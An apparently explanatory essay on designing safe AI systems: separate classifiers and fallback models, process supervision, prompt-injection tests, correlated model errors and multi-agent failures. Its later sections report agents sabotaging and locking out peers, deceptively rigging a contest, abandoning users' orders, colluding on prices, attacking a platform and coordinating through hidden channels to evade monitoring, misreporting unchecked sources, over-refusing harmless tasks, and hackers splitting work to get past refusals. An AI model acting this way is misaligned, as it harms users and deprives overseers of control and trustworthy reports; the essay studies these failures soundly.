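The probe makes the safeguard less separate from the model. It works only with the model whose signals it reads, so developers have to train a new one for each model and can't build one for a model whose internals they can't access. If the model processes a dangerous request much as it would a harmless one, the probe may have no difference to detect.

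The probe, however, made the safeguards more diverse. On attempts to get around the safeguards, its scores agreed less with those of the separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. When the probe flags an exchange, the final system averages the probe's score with the separate classifier's, which can offset some of the errors each makes.

### Fable and Mythos

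When a classifier detects a dangerous request, a fallback model can respond instead, as Claude Opus 4.8 does for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's apps switch automatically and tell the user, while developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason unless they turn on the fallback.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the subjects that trigger Fable 5's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on frontier AI development. When the classifiers trigger, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

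A fallback makes a false alarm less costly, which lets the developer use a more sensitive classifier. Let H be the harm from answering a dangerous request, C the cost of stopping a harmless one, and p the chance that a request is dangerous. Stopping it is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or when

p > C / (C + H)

If H is 999 times C, the classifier should stop any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If an answer from the weaker model cuts C to a fifth, the threshold drops to about 1 in 5,000.

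Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers very sensitive. The system card says the company put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* warns that the classifiers will sometimes catch harmless requests, including phrases that only touch on a related topic. SecurityWeek reported from early usage data that at most 5 percent of sessions had a fallback. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent for the newer Constitutional Classifiers, because it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests.

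Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change made to the classifiers in August, two months after launch, to reduce false alarms. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. If the change removed only false alarms, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks had been unnecessary.

A false alarm can also affect more than one answer. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, the conversation stays with Opus 4.8 after a fallback, and the user has to start a new conversation to return to Fable 5. Anthropic recommends Fable 5 for projects that can last for days, so an early false alarm could leave most of the work to the weaker model. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, which falls back less often. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it uses a probe to screen every request and sends only the flagged ones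 for a further check.

Because the safeguards are separate from the weights, Anthropic can also offer the same model as Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant classifiers, to vetted partners. A vetted security team can get help with work that Fable 5 would pass to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic doesn't have to train a second model.

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, they protect it only while Anthropic is running it. According to the system card, a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't currently believe that such states are prioritizing this.

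### Supervising steps instead of outcomes

Neither privilege separation nor a classifier shows whether an AI system reached an ordinary business decision for good reasons. The research organisation Ought (2022) argued that developers should "supervise process" rather than outcomes. In a process-based system, people can understand how the task divides into parts and supervise the reasoning in each, whereas training an outcome-based system rewards the final result, however the system reached it.

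Ought gives the example of an AI adviser on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train an outcome-based adviser on later business returns, so that it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and the supervisor would have AI tools to help evaluate them. An intermediate system would take its options from people but use an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among them. The online shop's system that delayed an audit comes close to this design, because it used a profit forecast to make the final choice.

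Ought also had a practical argument for supervising the steps of a system's reasoning. Outcome-based training is difficult for tasks such as making a 20-year forecast, designing a government policy or developing a new theory, because the results arrive too late or nobody can measure them. People can still judge whether each step of the reasoning is sound. In the longer term, Ought expected this supervision to prevent disasters from systems that learn to score well on a measure without achieving the goal it is meant to track.

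Checking each step can greatly improve reliability. If a task has 20 steps and the system has an independent 99 percent chance of getting each one right, it gets all 20 right 82 percent of the time. A person who checks every step and catches nine out of ten errors raises that to 98 percent. But at two minutes a step, the checks take 40 minutes per task, and an organization with 100 such tasks a day would need about eight people checking full time.

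Readable steps can also lower performance, though the available measurements come from systems built for other reasons. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the team that worked through a question in planned steps scored about four points lower than a single agent with 1,000 thinking tokens. The two strongest models scored 13.4 points lower with CaMeL, whose steps people can read before the program runs. But a plan can also help. In the study by Żywot and colleagues, an orchestrator that kept a record of completed steps did much better at competition mathematics than a single agent of the same size.

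Critics of process supervision expect outcome-trained systems to outperform process-supervised ones wherever results are quick and easy to measure. AlphaGo Zero, for example, beat the original AlphaGo without learning from human games. A supervisor who approved only moves that made sense to human experts would probably have blocked some of its best ones. A company that accepts only steps its staff understand may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

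Anthropic's advice to users of Claude Cowork partly supports the critics. Anthropic recommends writing out the steps when the process matters, as when a company must calculate a figure the same way every time. Otherwise, it recommends describing the goal, because detailed instructions can limit the model to steps the user thought of. Cowork shows its plan as it works, so a user can correct a wrong step early without having to approve each one.

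Even careful supervision can miss a harmful plan if each step looks reasonable, and the written reasoning may not be what determined the answer. That reasoning may also become harder to read. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language.

### Training safe behaviour into one model

A developer can instead train the model itself to ignore planted instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This needs no second model and adds no handoff or delay. The model can also read everything relevant to the task, which avoids CaMeL's main drawback.

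Newer models are much better at resisting prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models.

| Model | Harmless tasks solved without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
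| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 solved the most harmless tasks and resisted every attack, so separation would have had a downside and no measurable benefit on this test. Flash Lite's low rate of successful attacks is less impressive, because a model that fails most harmless tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. The version of CaMeL for teams stopped every attack on all five models.

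GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, but the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.4 percent. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that stronger attacks might succeed, and that large-scale testing has found weaknesses in every frontier model. CaMeL's guarantee about which actions a program can take holds however persuasive the attack is, while a trained model's resistance has to be measured again for each new kind of attack.

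Training can also make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the tasks resembled a security test. That count is hard to reconcile with its 69.1 percent success rate, unless some refusals came after the work was done or in other runs. Some refusals may have come from Fable 5's separate classifiers, which can block requests, rather than from its training.

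Safeguards trained into a model's weights are slower to change than separate ones. Anthropic could correct Fable 5's biology classifiers two months after launch without retraining the model. Restrictions built into the model would also be harder to relax for vetted users. But a skill the model never learned is missing even from a stolen copy. Anthropic took that approach with Opus 5 by keeping cybersecurity tasks out of its training, though this also withholds the skill from people who would use it for defence.

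The main weakness of relying on training alone is that nothing else stops the model when it makes a mistake. A separate safeguard adds a second barrier, though it helps less if the same attacks tend to get past both.

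## Failures that arise between components

A checker is less useful the more it misses the same errors as the component it checks. This overlap matters more in longer tasks, because one uncorrected mistake at any step can spoil the result.

### Reliability in a chain

Suppose the online shop's system takes ten steps to fix an invoice and has an independent 98 percent chance of getting each one right. It gets all ten right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A checker that gets 80 percent of errors corrected lowers the error rate per step from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, which raises the probability of getting all ten right to 0.996¹⁰, or about 0.96.

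In that calculation, the checker is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose instead that it can never detect half of them, perhaps because it makes the same mistake about Swiss tax as the model it checks. It still catches 80 percent of the other half, which is 40 percent of all errors. The error rate per step is then 1.2 percent, and the chance that all ten steps are correct is 0.988¹⁰, or about 0.89.

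| Checker | Errors left per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 82% |
| Corrects 80% of all errors | 0.4% | 96% |
| Corrects 80% of the half it can see | 1.2% | 89% |

Running the same checker again would add little. Even if repeated checks removed every error the checker can detect, the errors it can't detect would leave a 1 percent error rate per step, and the chance of completing ten steps without an error would be only 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

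The arithmetic is the same when one model takes all ten steps. But a model that reviews its own work will probably miss the same errors again, which is the usual reason for adding another component.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and chooses the output by vote. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Engineers calculate the reliability of such systems by assuming that the versions fail independently.

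Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested in the 1980s whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more.

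Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But in 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 tests. In two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The programmers hadn't copied from one another. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but can fail at the limited precision of the comparison they had to use. More than one checked for only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. Roughly half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at both universities made the shared ones. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

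The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the work. The original paper concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the usual calculation predicts, not that they are useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programs were developed would do little to prevent shared failures.

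### How often language models err alike

Two language models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, even when they come from different companies and might seem more independent than two students with the same specification. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On a larger set with 349 models, the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

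Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When a model graded a less accurate one, it gave too high a score because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the errors that a second model can't expose. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

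p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, one model errs 10 percent of the time and another errs 5 percent. The table applies the formula to those rates and two correlations they measured.

| Correlation between errors | Both accept the false claim | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
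|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 (average for different model families) | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 (average within a family) | 2.9% | 43% |
| Highest possible | 5.0% | 0% |

Choosing a checker from another family helps in this example, but leaves the pair far from independent. It helped even less in the actual data, which came from 15 open models. With one kind of probe of the models' internal signals, the rate of shared false acceptance was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another kind, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9 percent) than within them (8.4 percent). A checker that is more different can also be less accurate, which cancels the benefit. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to rely on the makers' names. The models in this study judged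 fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text another has written.

Adding more checkers runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

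k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91 percent of the time.

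Checks of a different kind can avoid this problem. Lean rejects a faulty proof even if every language model accepts it, and a program that adds up an invoice doesn't rely on a model's assumptions about Swiss tax. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a partial check that doesn't require known answers. They ask each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. The check misses errors when two models consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, which is how the more consistent systems in the study usually failed.

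### A taxonomy of team failures

Agents in a team can also fail without sharing any false belief. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of seven systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups.

System design failures include ignoring the task's requirements. ChatDev's simulated software company was asked for a chess game that accepts ordinary notation such as "Qd4", but built one in which players type coordinates. Failures of alignment between agents include withholding information. An agent responsible for a phone's functions had information that the login name had to be a phone number, but didn't pass it to the supervising agent, which kept trying the wrong name. Verification failures include shallow checks. An agent reviewing a chess program checked only that the code compiled, so it could have approved a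 game that broke the rules of chess.

Only the failures in the middle group require more than one agent. A single agent can also misread a request or skip a test, and a catalogue of failed teams can't show how much more often teams do so. Two repairs to ChatDev are better evidence that the design matters. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percent, and an added check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 percent.

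Later work has found similar failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team estimating probabilities in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view, much as in the hidden-profile groups. In another team, later stages settled on a confident figure without checking whether earlier stages had found any real evidence.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study with current models. It covers more than 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, had its own files and permissions, and could reach the others only by message. The study lists 20 types of failure.

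No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported that four news outlets agreed, but it hadn't opened any of them. In a legal case, an agent reported that an expert's report hadn't been provided, although another agent had it and the first had never asked for it. Whether agents contacted each other depended mainly on whether they were told in the task that a colleague held the missing documents.

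Noticing a problem wasn't always enough to stop it. A security agent marked a software package as malicious and told the release agent to block it, but the release agent shipped it. The security agent could send a message but had no authority to block the release. Checks worked when the system itself enforced them, as when a program compared two sets of results and rejected the release because they differed.

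Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging, which could have missed cases where an agent did check a source. They also designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results show which failures occur but not how often they would in ordinary use.

Newer models are better at noticing contradictions when they already have the evidence. In a test by Anthropic, an agent chose between options such as routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could work out which scout was unreliable by comparing them, without looking anything up. At the highest rate of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent.

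### Agents that make the same choices

Copies of one model often respond to the same situation in the same way. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments showed this even when the agents had almost complete freedom. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose to build either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents on similar projects ran into the same problems, although they could have warned one another.

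Agents that all behave the same way can overwhelm a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system of limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents started programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Repeating a request is sensible if only one agent does it, so a test of one agent would probably not have revealed the problem. An ordinary program that limited how often each agent could make requests would have prevented much of it.

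Agents can also coordinate against the wishes of the people they affect. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, competition should push prices down towards cost. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still colluded by reading the public listings and matching one another's prices to the penny, which left no messages as evidence.

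Among buyers, by contrast, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that some models colluded in almost every market when the instructions suggested it, others always refused, and none colluded unprompted. Together, the two studies show that collusion depends on more than the ability to communicate. Because they used different markets and instructions, they don't show whether sellers are more prone to collusion than buyers.

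### Three agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic also studied what happens when reasonable instructions conflict. It told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, and didn't mention the other copies. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they had done. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict went unresolved.

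Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98 percent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many truces the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. But the Mythos models were also effective at fighting, and often locked the other agents out before undoing the lockout and negotiating.

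In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict with a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had reasoned privately that it should propose measures that looked neutral but would probably favour it. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although none of the users had agreed to the contest.

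A single agent given all three orders would have had the contradiction in its context from the start and could have asked which order to follow. An orchestrator that assigned the work could have asked too. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that work in the same place without a common lead than about teams that have one.

### Permissions that combine

In that experiment, the harmful acts came from the agents themselves. A system can also become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended and stays within its permissions. Suppose one of the shop's agents can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company, while another can email anyone but can't open the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but if the first can send messages to the second, together they can email the records to a stranger.

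Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. Let r be the ability to read the records, s the ability to send email, and f the forbidden leak. A rule states that r and s together produce f. The closure of a set of abilities, written cl, is everything it leads to once all the applicable rules have been applied:

cl({r}) = {r}

cl({s}) = {s}

cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}

Both agents pass when tested separately because neither can reach f alone, but together they can reach it. Even careful tests of separate components therefore can't guarantee that the assembled system is safe. Spera acknowledges that the idea is old, since security specialists have studied combined privileges for decades.

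Spera found that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Such combinations are therefore common, though the figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

The theorem also suggests a check to run before connecting the agents. A program can start with all their abilities, apply the rules until nothing new appears, and see whether the result includes anything forbidden. This is quick even for large systems. The hard part is writing a complete list of rules, because the program misses any combination that nobody thought of. The shop could also restrict the connection itself, for example by using ordinary code to keep customer records out of messages to the emailing agent.

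Dividing a task can similarly hide its purpose. Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers got past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring by splitting the operation into parts that looked harmless and giving them to separate Claude agents. An agent that saw the whole plan would have had more reason to refuse.

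### Who is responsible

If the shop's records leak, one employee may have granted permission to read them, another permission to send email, and a third may have connected the agents. Each decision could look reasonable. The first difficulty is finding out what happened. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that failed runs often finish without any error message. When it used several language models to determine why a run had failed, their answers sometimes differed.

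The question becomes harder when agents belong to different people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks in a live test environment with email, chat and file access, while 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. They distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the provider of its model and everyone else who can talk to it. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The agents could also edit their own instructions, so an owner might be held responsible for behaviour that wasn't in the original instructions.

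*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) starts from two principles, that people are responsible only for what they helped to cause and only as far as they could have known about it. If three people contributed to a leak and these principles made each responsible for at most a fifth of it, at least two fifths of the responsibility would belong to nobody. The paper proves that once the people and agents in a group are jointly autonomous enough, no rule can respect both principles and still assign all the responsibility. Below that level, such a rule exists.

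A law or contract could still hold someone responsible despite the theorem. The shop's owner could be liable for any leak by the shop's agents, whatever the owner knew, as manufacturers are for some defective products. That would make it clear who is responsible, but it would give up part of the second principle.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models, during a cybersecurity test. An outside critic quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) asked whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or its subagents had drifted from its values. The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face, so it was unclear how the law applied.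 A single agent would have raised the same legal question, but investigators would have had only one context to search for the decision to attack.

### Readable messages and shared failures

Defenders of separate components can answer that people can also see and stop failures at the boundaries between them. The repairs to ChatDev and the automatic checks in Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios both worked at such boundaries. The agents in the price experiment put their agreement in writing, whereas a single model setting every seller's price would have needed no messages.

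The Hugging Face attack shows that readable messages are not enough to prevent failures between agents. According to Anderson, the agents left one another notes in an internal OpenAI system, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI once cleared the notes without realising what they were, and the agents started again. But OpenAI had turned off its usual monitoring for these tests, so the case doesn't show how well active monitoring would have worked.

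In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had pressed a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code during a security test, and had used public code repositories to coordinate between runs that should have been separate. In both incidents, the agents communicated through channels that nobody had set up, so a developer who monitored only the official messages would miss it.

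It is harder to say whether communication caused the harm. Anderson reports that OpenAI's agents used attack methods that others had shared, which made them more capable. But he thinks agents were unlikely to find the notes unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. No one has published a comparison with agents that couldn't communicate.

A single model can fail everywhere at once, but so can most agent teams. If the agents are all copies of one model, a situation that makes one misbehave may affect them all. Anderson therefore recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that switching families would help only modestly with factual errors. They didn't test whether it helps more against misbehaviour.

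Shared services create the same exposure. On November 11, 2026, customers of OpenAI's Workspace Agents could not start new runs for 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026). Splitting a product into more components doesn't protect it from such an outage if they all depend on one provider, and it can make outages more frequent. If a system needs five services, each available 99.9 percent of the time, and their outages are independent, all five are available 99.5 percent of the time, which means about 44 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 for one service.

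Separate components make a system more dependable only when one can take over from another. A shop that can switch to a second company's model would keep working through an outage at the first, but it would have to maintain and test its prompts for both models.
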